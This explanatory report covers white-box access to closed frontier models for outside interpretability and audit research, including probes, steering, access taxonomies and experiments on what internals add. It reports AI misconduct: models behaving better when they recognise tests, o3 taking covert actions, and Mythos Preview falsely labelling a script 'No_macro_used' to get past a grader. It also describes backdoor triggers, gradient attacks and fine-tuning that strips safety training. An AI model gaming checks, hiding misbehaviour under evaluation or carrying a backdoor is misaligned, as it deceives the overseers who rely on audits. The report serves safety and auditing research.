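# White-box research access to closed frontier AI models for outside interpretability researchers

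## What outside researchers want to see inside closed models

Interpretability is the study of which quantities inside an AI model carry which information and how they produce the output. Most researchers have difficulty studying the most capable large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, because the developers keep the weights (the learned numbers that define a model) on their own servers. Everyone else uses these closed models through a product or a programming interface, which takes in text and returns text. White-box research access is an arrangement that lets outsiders examine and alter what happens between the input and the output.

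Outside researchers want to see inside closed models because a model's text is weak evidence of how the model produced it. Two models can give the same answer through different internal computations. The "chain of thought" that many models write before answering provides some of the missing information, but it may be getting less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and treats this as a reason to monitor internal activity directly. Anthropic's staff can do that with Anthropic's models, but researchers elsewhere can mostly do it only with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

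### One prompt, step by step

Software first cuts a prompt such as "The capital of Peru is" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) gives the example of "computation", which may become "com", "put" and "ation". The model then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that is typically thousands long.

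These vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between positions in the text, so the vector at "is" picks up information about "capital" and "Peru". A feed-forward step then transforms the vector at each position separately. Each step adds its result to the existing vector, and researchers call the running total the residual stream.

The weights are the entries of the matrices that the layers multiply the vectors by. They stay the same for every prompt, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. The activations are the vectors themselves and the intermediate results inside each layer. The model computes them anew for each prompt, and they disappear afterwards unless somebody saves them. A researcher who reads activations therefore learns what the model computed on particular inputs without having a copy of the model.

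After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. If z<sub>i</sub> is the logit of token i, the probability of that token is e^(z<sub>i</sub>/T) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. T is the "temperature", a setting that controls how random the output is. If "Lima" has a logit of 12 and "Cusco" has a logit of 9, "Lima" is e³, or about 20, times as probable at a temperature of 1. Some programming interfaces return the logarithm of a token's probability, called its log-probability. A sampling rule picks one token, the software appends it to the text, and the process repeats.

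To compute gradients, a researcher picks a quantity, such as the log-probability of "Lima", and software works backwards through the layers to find how much a small change in each weight, activation or input vector would raise or lower it. If g is the gradient at some activation vector, a small change δ to that vector shifts the log-probability by roughly g · δ. Developers use gradients to update the weights during training, but a researcher can use them without changing the weights, to find which parts of the computation the answer is most sensitive to.

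### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

A probe is a small classifier trained on activations. To find out whether a layer carries information about lying, a researcher collects activations from answers already labelled honest or dishonest, then fits a formula such as σ(w · h + b), where h is the activation vector, w and b are learned numbers, and σ converts the result to a probability. If the probe sorts new examples correctly, the information is present at that layer, but the model may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, warns researchers to be careful about what they conclude from presence alone. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, use the word more broadly for any trained model that estimates the property under audit from what an auditor can obtain, even if that is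 only outputs.

Sparse autoencoders address a different difficulty, which is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things and is therefore hard for people to interpret. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector as a short weighted sum of "features", h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where the directions d come from a large learned set and almost all the coefficients f are zero for any one input. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features at once. Researchers then read the texts on which a feature is active and try to name it. By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, the method worked on models with billions of parameters. It requires activations from a very large body of text, so permission to inspect a few hundred prompts would be too little, although it would be enough for some probes.

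In steering, the researcher adds a multiple of a direction d to the activations h at a chosen layer, replacing h with h + αd, and compares the model's output with and without the change. This gives causal evidence that a probe alone cannot. The researcher must be able to write to the activations as well as read them.

### Labels for access, and where they blur

Black-box access, a term from software testing, means sending inputs and seeing outputs, sometimes with the written chain of thought. It can go well beyond what a paying customer gets. Companies gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models and the raw chains of thought for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. That still counts as black-box access here because it included no activations or other internal numbers.

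Grey-box access adds some internals, such as log-probabilities or selected activations. White-box access lets researchers read and change activations, compute gradients and fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen data), whether or not they have a copy of the weights. Outside-the-box access covers information about the model's development and deployment, such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. It can accompany any of the other three. METR also had some access of this kind, to non-public information about how the companies used and monitored their models internally.

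Authors draw these lines in different places. The table compares *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) with *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

| Operation | Casper and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| See token probabilities | Grey-box | Grey-box |
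| Read activations | Grey-box | Grey-box |
| Change activations, compute gradients | White-box | White-box |
| Fine-tune on one's own data | White-box | Grey-box |
| Fine-tune with one's own loss function (the formula that training minimises) | White-box | White-box |
| Copy the weights | White-box | Not listed |

Other papers count reading activations as white-box access. Goyal and colleagues place white-box access at the far end of the scale they use and define it as seeing all internal representations, without requiring possession of the weights. Lindsey likewise calls monitoring "white-box" when it inspects activations. Even a single paper's definitions can be hard to apply. Casper and colleagues give neuron activations as an example of what grey-box access may include, but their summary of techniques marks mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal mechanisms, as impossible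 with grey-box access. They also coin the term "de facto white-box" access for cases where the user may run any process on the model but cannot copy its parameters, and they class this as a very light shade of grey-box access.

An offer of "grey-box access" might allow a probe study, or it might mean only log-probabilities. A request that uses the label should therefore also name the operation, such as "read activations at every layer, for up to ten million tokens", which cannot be misread in that way.

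### Who the outsiders are, and what they are asking for

A 2026 forum post, *Model access for third-parties*, gives a deliberately broad list of outsiders. The list includes university laboratories, independent interpretability researchers, groups that develop safety techniques for developers to adopt, evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. It leaves out the public and the staff of rival AI developers.

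Some definitions of "outside researcher" are narrower, and they determine who may apply to a programme. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, count only people who work outside the developer on a not-for-profit basis or for a recognised public-interest mission. An interpretability company such as Goodfire would have trouble qualifying under that definition, although it may use the same methods as a university group.

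The purpose of outside access matters more than who employs the outsiders. Research access is for learning about models in general, such as how they represent truth and falsehood or whether a monitoring method works on large models, while audit access is for testing a particular claim about a particular model, such as a developer's statement that its new system does not sabotage safety work. An auditor needs the exact version that the developer plans to release, and often needs it quickly. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. A researcher can often use an older model, but it has to stay available and unchanged throughout the study, and preferably long enough for somebody else to repeat it. The researcher also has to be able to publish the findings in enough detail to be useful to people who study other models. An arrangement designed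 for audits may meet none of these needs.

Studying a model also differs from using one to get work done. *Model access for third-parties* is mainly about use. It argues for "model access parity", a small gap between the models available to developers' staff and those available to outsiders, because AI labour speeds up safety research. One commenter replied that studying models requires different access, namely interfaces for fine-tuning and for model internals, and the ability to write the opening of a model's answer. The commenter rated this access as about equally important.

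Announcements about "researcher access" are often about using models. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* promised free ChatGPT for up to 200,000 researchers. A subscription may help many of them with their work, but it does not let them see the model's activations.

### From structured access to the position in 2026

The idea of a middle way between publishing a model and keeping it entirely private can be traced fairly clearly to *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022). *Structured Access* argues that a model file is both information that people can copy and a tool that people can use, so a developer can let others use the tool without giving them the information. Structured access is a controlled interaction with two sets of restrictions. Use controls govern who may do what with the system. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around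 those limits by altering the system or building their own version. OpenAI's interface to GPT-3 was an early example. Shevlane already suggested that developers could let academics run interpretability tests on an otherwise private model without giving them a copy.

For an October 2023 whitepaper, Bucknall and Trager reviewed published studies and interviewed researchers to learn what access to closed models outside researchers would need. They sorted access into sampling, fine-tuning, inspecting internals, modifying internals, and "meta" information such as training data, and they urged developers to build dedicated research interfaces. Their proposed core features included logits, stable versions and fine-tuning, but not reading or changing activations, even though they found that interpretability work often needs both.

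Developers have not filled that gap with any general service. In 2024 Harrington and Vermeulen wrote that the deeper access some research requires was unavailable, and that developers controlled access to the programmes that did exist. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, write that the interfaces to most widely deployed language models expose log-probabilities at best. In one respect, access has narrowed. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, both from the early 2020s, that gives the probability of a token the user chooses. Nor do they know of any that provides its internal states. They conclude that closed models are insufficient for mechanistic interpretability and that open-weight models are only sometimes sufficient, because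 some questions also require training data or training code.

Black-box access is also the norm for evaluators, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). In 2026, a university group can usually get text and perhaps some log-probabilities from closed models, and full internals from open-weight ones. A group without the hardware for a very large open-weight model can use a shared service. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes one, led from Northeastern University, that runs researchers' experiments remotely. Such a service helps with the cost of computing but doesn't open up closed weights. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists interpretability among the benefits of releasing weights, because some of this research needs direct access to parameters that programming interfaces do not give.

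As far as the public record shows in early December 2026, no university group has had access to the activations or weights of a closed frontier model. The closest recent development is a pilot in which evaluators work on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as participants. Commenters on *Model access for third-parties* recall that around 2023 OpenAI gave outsiders the base version of GPT-4, which had not yet been trained to be an assistant, but they don't mention access to its internals.

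Private arrangements may still exist, since the statement by Michaelov and colleagues covers only the access they know developers provide and could easily miss an unannounced collaboration. Outside groups do not always disclose special access. In the same forum discussion, one participant suggested that disclosure could attract hackers and lead other organisations to demand equal treatment, while others objected that evaluators should not bar themselves from complaining publicly about poor access. A secret arrangement would be little help to a university negotiating its first agreement, because the university could not cite it as a precedent.

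## The argument that black-box access is not enough for an audit

Evaluators of closed models usually get black-box access. In 2024 Casper and colleagues argued that no rigorous audit can rest on it alone. In outline, their argument is:

1. The outputs that an auditor sees are a tiny sample of a model's possible behaviour.
2. Access to internals lets an auditor attack the model more effectively, and so find failures that ordinary testing misses.
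3. Internals also help to explain why a model behaves as it does, which gives the auditor grounds to predict its behaviour on inputs that nobody has tried.
4. Fine-tuning exposes abilities that a model has but does not normally display.
5. An audit that leaves out these methods therefore misses faults that it could have found, and may give people false confidence in the model.

Casper and colleagues support the first four premises with a survey of published techniques. A survey is weaker support for the fifth, because a technique can work in a paper and still find nothing new in a real audit. Researchers began running controlled comparisons of auditors with different tools only more recently.

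### How little a clean set of outputs can establish

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 20 tokens, so auditors can test only a sample. If a model fails at a rate p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent random prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. A million prompts without a failure therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about three in a million. At that rate, a service that handles a billion messages a day could still fail about 3,000 times a day.

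That calculation also holds only if the auditor's prompts resemble real use. People trying to make a model misbehave send unusual prompts, and a developer who knows the test questions can train the model to do well on them without fixing the underlying flaw.

Some faults are practically impossible to find by querying a model. Suppose someone has tampered with a model's training data so that the model writes malware only when the prompt contains a particular string of eight tokens. There are 10⁴⁰ such strings. An auditor who tried a billion of them every second would need, on average, more than 10²³ years to find the right one. Casper and colleagues list hidden triggers like this, called backdoors, among the failures that black-box methods do not find reliably.

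### What attacks, diagnosis and fine-tuning add

In this literature, an attack is an input designed to make a model fail. Gradients make attacks much faster to design. Let L measure how far the model is from giving the forbidden answer, and let g be the gradient of L with respect to e, the vector of the token at one position in the prompt. Replacing that token with one whose vector is e′ changes L by roughly (e′ − e) · g. One backward pass therefore gives an estimate for every possible swap at every position, or about two million swaps for a 20-token prompt. The auditor runs the few hundred most promising swaps, keeps the best one and repeats the process.

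An auditor who sees only outputs must try token swaps blindly or estimate the gradient from many queries. Casper and colleagues describe many black-box attacks as indirect or inefficient versions of white-box ones. Gradient methods also find failures triggered by strings that look like gibberish, which a human tester would be very unlikely to type.

This search might still not find the eight-token password. If the trigger works only when all eight tokens are right, getting seven right may bring the model no closer to complying, and the gradient then doesn't help find the eighth. A latent-space attack avoids this problem by changing the activations at a middle layer. The auditor looks for a small vector δ such that the model writes the malware when its activations are h + δ instead of h, so the search doesn't need the password. Finding such a vector would be a warning that the model is close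 to writing the malware, but it wouldn't identify the trigger. It could also be a false alarm, because some activations that the search finds may not arise from any text.

Diagnosis means finding causes, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) provides a good example. A natural language autoencoder consists of two models. The activation verbaliser turns an activation vector into a short text, and the other model estimates the original vector from that text. Training rewards the pair for accurate estimates, in the hope that the text will describe what the vector encodes.

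Researchers at Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy, although its instructions were to report tool results accurately. From the output alone, this could look like deliberate misreporting. The verbaliser's texts suggested that the model had computed 491 before it used the calculator and then relied on that earlier result. A separate method, which traces the features that contribute to an answer, supported this. A developer would fix this fault quite differently from a tendency to deceive.

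In another case, early versions of the same model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or Arabic. The verbaliser's texts indicated that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of the other language well before it switched. This led the researchers to training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. They needed the training data to confirm the cause, which supports Casper and colleagues' further claim that auditors also need outside-the-box access.

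Casper and colleagues use the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users. Suppose an auditor worries that a model answers conservatives and liberals differently. By testing outputs, the auditor can only collect examples in which the model doesn't visibly pander. It would be better evidence against pandering if no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, because a model cannot adapt to something it does not represent.

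An auditor is unlikely to find that a model holds no information about a user's politics. A capable model can repeat what the user has said about their politics, so the information must be available somewhere inside it, and a probe that failed to find it would probably be a poor probe. The better test seems to be steering, in which the auditor changes the model's representation of the user's politics and checks whether its answers change.

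Fine-tuning can reveal dangerous capabilities because training a model to refuse dangerous requests can leave the underlying knowledge in place. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers undid a model's safety training almost entirely with a small number of harmful examples. An auditor who does the same learns what the model could do for somebody who stole the weights or found a way around the refusals. In the password example, fine-tuning would show that the model can write malware, but not that a password exists. Heavy fine-tuning can teach a new skill instead of exposing an old one, so the auditor should use few examples and test the model on tasks those examples do not cover.

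### Models that recognise tests

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a policy post written with the AI-auditing nonprofit AVERI, adds the newer premise that models can recognise tests and may behave better in them. The post cites system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Muse Spark all wrote that they might be in a test.

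A model that can recognise tests is a worse problem for an auditor than a small sample. Suppose it recognises a fraction a of the auditor's tests, and misbehaves at rate q in those and at rate p in the rest. The auditor measures aq + (1 − a)p, but what matters after release is mostly p. Running more tests makes the measurement more precise but doesn't remove the gap between it and p. If the model recognises every test and always behaves well in them, the auditor measures zero whatever p is.

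In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo Research looked for covert actions, in which a model hides or misrepresents something relevant to its task. When the researchers removed evaluation-aware reasoning from the chain of thought of OpenAI's o3, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The starting rates differ, presumably because the first edit used transcripts that already contained such reasoning and the second used transcripts that didn't. Both changes fit the premise that a model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested.

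Apollo Research correctly notes that standard black-box access does not let outsiders edit a model's reasoning, but the experiment did not need activations or gradients. So the experiment supports a request to see and rewrite the raw chain of thought, which a developer could grant without exposing any internal numbers.

**Reading activations without editing them.** Editing the chain of thought doesn't help if a model recognises a test without saying so in writing. Apollo Research cites two Anthropic findings on this, both of which need some care to interpret.

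Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes automated audits in which another model led Mythos Preview through simulated scenarios. Staff discarded transcripts in which the scenario itself mentioned testing, then applied an activation verbaliser at the start of each of the model's turns to look for awareness of being tested. They found no awareness in 83.0% of turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4% and awareness in 7.6%. *Evaluation Awareness*, a web page that lists the values in the card's chart, splits the 7.6% into 6.5% unverbalised only, 0.8% verbalised only and 0.3% both. The model therefore verbalised awareness in 1.1% of turns. If the verbaliser was right, somebody who read only the transcripts would have missed about six in seven of the aware turns.

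As a control, Anthropic examined about 2,700 turns of its staff's real use of Claude Code, its coding tool, and found unverbalised awareness in seven, or roughly 0.3%. Rates of such awareness were particularly high in some scenarios that auditors care about, such as when the model faces shutdown or has a lot of autonomy in a high-stakes situation. But Anthropic saw no obvious difference in the model's alignment scores between these scenarios and the others.

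The second finding, 16%, comes from a different model and a single test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of test awareness in 16% of transcripts from a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, although Claude never voiced any suspicion. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems, and under 1% in real conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 for all these experiments. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the whole transcript as aware if the verbaliser's text for any one of them suggested a test. This share of transcripts is not comparable with the share of turns for Mythos Preview.

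Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rule arbitrary and recommend the measure only for comparing tests or conditions. It gave sensible results in those comparisons. It fell or stayed level when they rewrote test prompts to be more realistic. It rose when they steered the model towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered it away.

**Changing a model's activations.** Those percentages measure how often a model recognises a test, not how much the recognition affects its behaviour. Researchers can measure that effect by suppressing the recognition. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests, but roughly 8% after Anthropic's interpretability team subtracted an evaluation-awareness direction from its activations.

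The same intervention had less effect on an early version of Mythos Preview. Anthropic reports moderate increases in misaligned behaviour, mostly cooperation with users' misuse, and little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. Even with its awareness suppressed, the model misbehaved less often than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. Steering in random directions had smaller effects or no significant effect, so disturbing the model probably doesn't fully explain the increase.

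| Model | What researchers found | What they needed |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Covert actions 13.2% → 24.2% without evaluation-aware reasoning, 24.5% → 18.6% with it | Raw chain of thought and the ability to edit it |
| Mythos Preview | Unverbalised awareness alone in 6.5% of turns | Reading activations, plus a trained verbaliser |
| Opus 4.6 | Unverbalised awareness in 16% of transcripts from one coding test | Reading activations, plus a trained verbaliser |
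| Sonnet 4.5 | Misalignment 0% → roughly 8% with awareness suppressed | Changing activations |
| Mythos Preview, early version | Moderate increase in misaligned behaviour with awareness suppressed | Changing activations |

The verbaliser and the model that rebuilds the activations both start as copies of the model under study, then go through reinforcement learning. An outside auditor would therefore have to train modified copies of the closed model or borrow the developer's verbaliser.

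Apollo Research concludes that evaluators must assume that evaluation awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box result. The evidence from Mythos Preview supports a weaker claim, since the effect there was modest and limited to some behaviours. Apollo's assumption is easier to defend as a working rule, because an evaluator without access to internals can't tell whether a new model is more like Sonnet 4.5 or Mythos Preview.

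The post makes three recommendations:

- Outside evaluators should get, at a minimum, raw chains of thought, fine-tuning, variants of the model with fewer safety mitigations, all relevant tools and intermediate activations.
- If a developer suppresses evaluation awareness by steering in its own tests, outside evaluators should be able to do the same.
- Outside evaluators should have access parity, meaning access equivalent to what the developer's own evaluators used, unless the developer can show that this is unnecessary or that an alternative works as well.

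Apollo Research sells evaluations of this kind and would benefit from the access it recommends. Three of Casper's co-authors worked there, so it is not independent of the 2024 argument either.

### Whether the tools are good enough

Interpretability may be too immature for an audit to depend on. Supporters of deeper access concede much of this. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets out the field's unsolved problems, and four of its authors, including Casper and Sharkey, also co-wrote the 2024 paper. Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind have moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks towards narrower problems on which they can measure progress. In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that tools for translating activations into text were becoming the basis of Anthropic's production monitors, but were not yet reliable enough to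 be a primary line of defence.

The awareness experiments support this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbaliser makes false claims about the text the model is reading at a substantial rate, and that more training did not reduce that rate. Anthropic also built a probe for evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview, but it was noisy and correlated only weakly with the verbaliser's results. In one training transcript, the verbaliser described reasoning about a grader on about 10% of the tokens, while sparse autoencoders showed no feature for it. Anthropic suspects the sparse autoencoders are at fault, but an outsider couldn't tell from the published results whether that is right.

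The objection matters less for attacks and fine-tuning, because auditors can judge the results from the model's output, such as whether a prompt makes it write malware, without interpreting activations. An unreliable tool can also supply leads for the auditor to check by other means, as it did with the badly translated training examples.

The objection does weaken Casper and colleagues' hope that understanding a model's computations could provide evidence that a fault is absent. In *Whatever the Odds*, Henry (2026) quotes Neel Nanda, who is optimistic that interpretability can "demonstrate misalignment" but adds that "failure to do so tells us little". With current tools, then, white-box access should help an auditor find more faults, but it does not let the auditor certify that there are none.

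### Whether something less would do

An auditor who could have only one thing beyond ordinary outputs might well choose the raw chain of thought, which is readable and easy to provide. It sometimes reveals what activation tools miss. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, the written reasoning showed evaluation awareness more often than the verbaliser's output did, apparently because the verbaliser sampled only 50 tokens of a response several thousand tokens long.

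*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends monitoring models' written reasoning alongside other methods, but warns that this approach is imperfect and may be fragile. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tracked the properties that make models monitorable, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of them are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning, so an auditor has reason to want both visible reasoning and white-box access.

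A training episode in Anthropic's card shows what black-box and white-box access can each reveal. Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, used them anyway, and put a variable called No_macro_used, set to True, at the top of its script. Anyone who read the code could have caught the false label. But the model's written reasoning never mentioned a grader, and only the verbaliser's texts described the label as a trick to get past one. Anthropic did not test whether this hidden reasoning caused the behaviour.

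Open-weight models can partly stand in for closed ones. Casper and colleagues themselves note that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by building them on an open model and then trying them on the closed ones. Open models are also good enough for developing many methods, and Anthropic has released code and trained natural language autoencoders for several of them.

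An audit, though, examines one particular model, and the awareness results suggest that even a closely related model is a poor substitute. Suppressing awareness raised Sonnet 4.5's failure rate from zero to 8% but had a much milder effect on Mythos Preview, a model from the same developer. If an attack developed on an open model also works on the closed model, it proves that the closed model has a fault, but the auditor learns little if it fails, because an attack developed on the closed model itself might have succeeded.

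Some developers run these tests themselves. Almost every figure above came from Anthropic's staff studying the company's own models. Anthropic's system card for the later Claude Mythos 5 again describes rates of evaluation awareness as significant, notes that the model does not always verbalise this awareness, and introduces more detailed measurements of it. A developer deserves some credit for publishing unflattering results about its own model.

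Outsiders can't vary the choices behind a developer's results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a model from earlier research that had been deliberately trained to have a hidden motive, and tried to read the motive from its activations. The motive appeared in the text produced by a natural language autoencoder trained just before the middle layer. It did not appear in the text from one trained two-thirds of the way through the model, although that text often included particular behaviours that followed from the motive. A developer could publish only the second result and mislead readers without writing anything false. Casper and colleagues point out that developers also have reasons to limit what auditors see, since an audit could expose poor performance or weak risk management and lead to reputational harm or legal liability.

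Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standardised claims about risk that someone could cleanly check. If Cotra is right, even an outsider with full access would have no agreed standard to judge the model against. That is a reason to let more people try different methods on the same model, but it also means that access alone won't make AI evaluation resemble financial auditing.

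### How far the conclusion reaches

Whether black-box access is enough for an audit depends on what the auditor wants to claim. One transcript of a model writing malware proves that the model can do so, but black-box access is not enough to show that a fault is absent or rare under attack, or to explain what causes it. An audit based on outputs alone can therefore be sound if the report discloses the auditor's access and limits its claims accordingly. Casper and colleagues make disclosure of access and methods one of their two main conclusions. They also consider white-box and outside-the-box access necessary but not sufficient, because audits can fail for other reasons, including the incentives of the people who conduct and commission them.

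The argument also does not require anyone outside the developer to hold the weights. In Casper and colleagues' comparison, de facto white-box access permits every attack, interpretability method and fine-tuning test that they list, and full white-box access adds only the ability to copy the parameters. The paper argues for a well-equipped auditor on the developer's servers, so it does not support a university's request to download the weights.

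Academics need a separate argument, even when they ask for less than the weights. Most academic questions are about language models in general, so the researcher has to explain why an open-weight model won't do. Evaluation awareness might be one reason. If it grows with capability, as Apollo Research expects, the best open-weight models may show too little of it to study. Researchers can check this before they approach a developer, using the autoencoders that Anthropic has released for open models. A request that opened with the result would be stronger than one that opened with the 2024 paper.

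## Experiments that measure what internal access adds

A fair test of internal access gives auditors the same task with and without it. Researchers can run this test only on models whose internals they already have, so the evidence comes from open-weight models and from networks that researchers trained for the purpose. Internals helped a lot on some tasks and hardly at all on others, and in several experiments clever prompting worked better than using internals. The evidence therefore does not support a general rule that deeper access makes for a better audit.

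### A grid of access, data and compute

Goyal and colleagues provide the most systematic comparison. They point out that debates about access tend to leave out two other things an auditor needs, data and compute. They measure data as the number of queries the auditor can make, and compute as the number of parameters in the auditor's probe. A developer that refuses to show activations might still allow more queries, so it is useful to know how far extra queries can replace access to activations.

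The auditor starts with a property whose true value is known, such as whether an answer is a lie, and trains a probe for every combination of several levels of access ℓ, data n and compute p. This gives a score P(ℓ, n, p) at each point on a three-dimensional grid. Joining points with equal scores produces level curves, like the contour lines on a map. If a curve passes through one point with deep access and little data and another with shallow access and plenty of data, the auditor can trade one for the other. If the curves run parallel to the access axis, more access doesn't help.

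The lowest level of access is the model's output. The next adds logits or log-probabilities, and each level after that adds a hidden layer, starting nearest the output and working back towards the input. The study therefore measures the value of reading activations, but doesn't test steering, gradients or fine-tuning.

The scores are also lower bounds, since somebody with a better-designed probe might do more with the same resources.

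### Fairness gaps, substituted answers and lies

In this study, a classifier's fairness gap is the difference between its average predictions for two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of various sizes and had probes estimate each gap from 4 to 100 queries. Deeper access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. Extra queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, at least for probes with 10,000 or more parameters.

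A fairness gap is a difference in a model's outputs between groups, so an auditor can estimate it without seeing activations. If the auditor sends n/2 queries for each group and subtracts one average from the other, the standard error is at most 1/√n, or 0.1 with 100 queries. This bound depends only on the number of queries, and quadrupling them halves it.

Larger probes also cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10, but this probably has little bearing on fairness audits in general. With 100 queries, the probe had to take in 5,450 numbers, so the probes with the smallest budgets had layers only one neuron wide, whereas subtracting two averages requires no trained network.

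The next task was to catch a dishonest developer, who sometimes answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a similar input that gets the opposite prediction. A lender could do this to hide an embarrassing decision. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen dishonest response a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

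With predictions alone, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50 however many queries the auditor made and however large the probe was. A bare "yes" or "no" from an unfamiliar classifier contains no information about the input that produced it. Averaged over the other settings, access to the logit raised the AUROC by 0.08, the last hidden layer added 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first hidden layer 0.05. This brought the AUROC to only about 0.69, so access was necessary here but far from sufficient. The first layer probably helped because it is nearest the input and keeps information that later layers discard.

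The experiment assumes that a cheating developer provides the real activations for the substituted input. A developer that fabricated matching activations would be harder to catch, although Goyal and colleagues expect that faking them across many layers would be difficult. Cryptography or secure hardware is better suited to proving which model and input produced a response.

**Lie detection** is the task closest to what interpretability researchers do. The study used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In each transcript, a user asks whether a statement is true, and a system prompt tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. An answer counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and misjudged a statement that it otherwise judges correctly. The probe's input includes the question and the answer but not the system prompt.

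Averaged over the models, the AUROC was:

| Transcripts for training | No hidden layers | One hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Access to one hidden layer helped an auditor slightly more than having thirty times as much data, and having both helped most. Nearly all the benefit of access came from the first layer available to the probe, which was 97% of the way through the network. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 at any level of access.

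The benefit of full access varied more between models than the averages show. Probes using only the text of the answers reached 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, and full access added 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. Mistral was also the exception in that its probes kept improving with deeper layers and extra data could make up for missing layers. A regulator who set an access requirement by testing Gemma would set it too low for Mistral.

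### What happened with unfamiliar lies

A lie detector is of little use if it detects only the kinds of lie it was trained on, so Goyal and colleagues tested the same probes, without retraining, on other kinds. In one, a model falsely denies knowing the answer to a question from someone who has said they want to cause harm. In another, it picks a wrong answer under similar pressure, and in a third, it misdescribes itself.

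With all the data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On wrong answers given under pressure, it was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than guessing. On this kind of lie, the probes did best with log-probabilities, and adding hidden layers made them slightly worse. Training on more transcripts also usually hurt probes with access to hidden layers, lowering their AUROC on unfamiliar lies by 0.015 to 0.028 on average.

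The likely reason is overfitting. A hidden state contains far more detail than a summary of log-probabilities, including detail that applies only to the lies in the training set. Some of it may not concern lying. The probe did not have access to the system prompt, but the model did, so the model's activations may have revealed an instruction to lie. On Llama, the probes lost least on the third kind of lie, where the system prompt can also contain such an instruction.

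This weakens the main comparison, between 0.92 and 0.90. Part of the advantage of internals may come from detecting an instruction that a text-only auditor never saw. That instruction would be absent when a deployed model lies unprompted. A researcher who wants a general lie detector would probably gain more from a wider variety of labelled lies than from more layers.

### Hunting for planted behaviours

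A probe needs labelled examples of what it should detect, but an auditor often doesn't know what to look for. Auditing games test this more open-ended search. Researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour, then ask people or AI agents who don't know what it is to find it.

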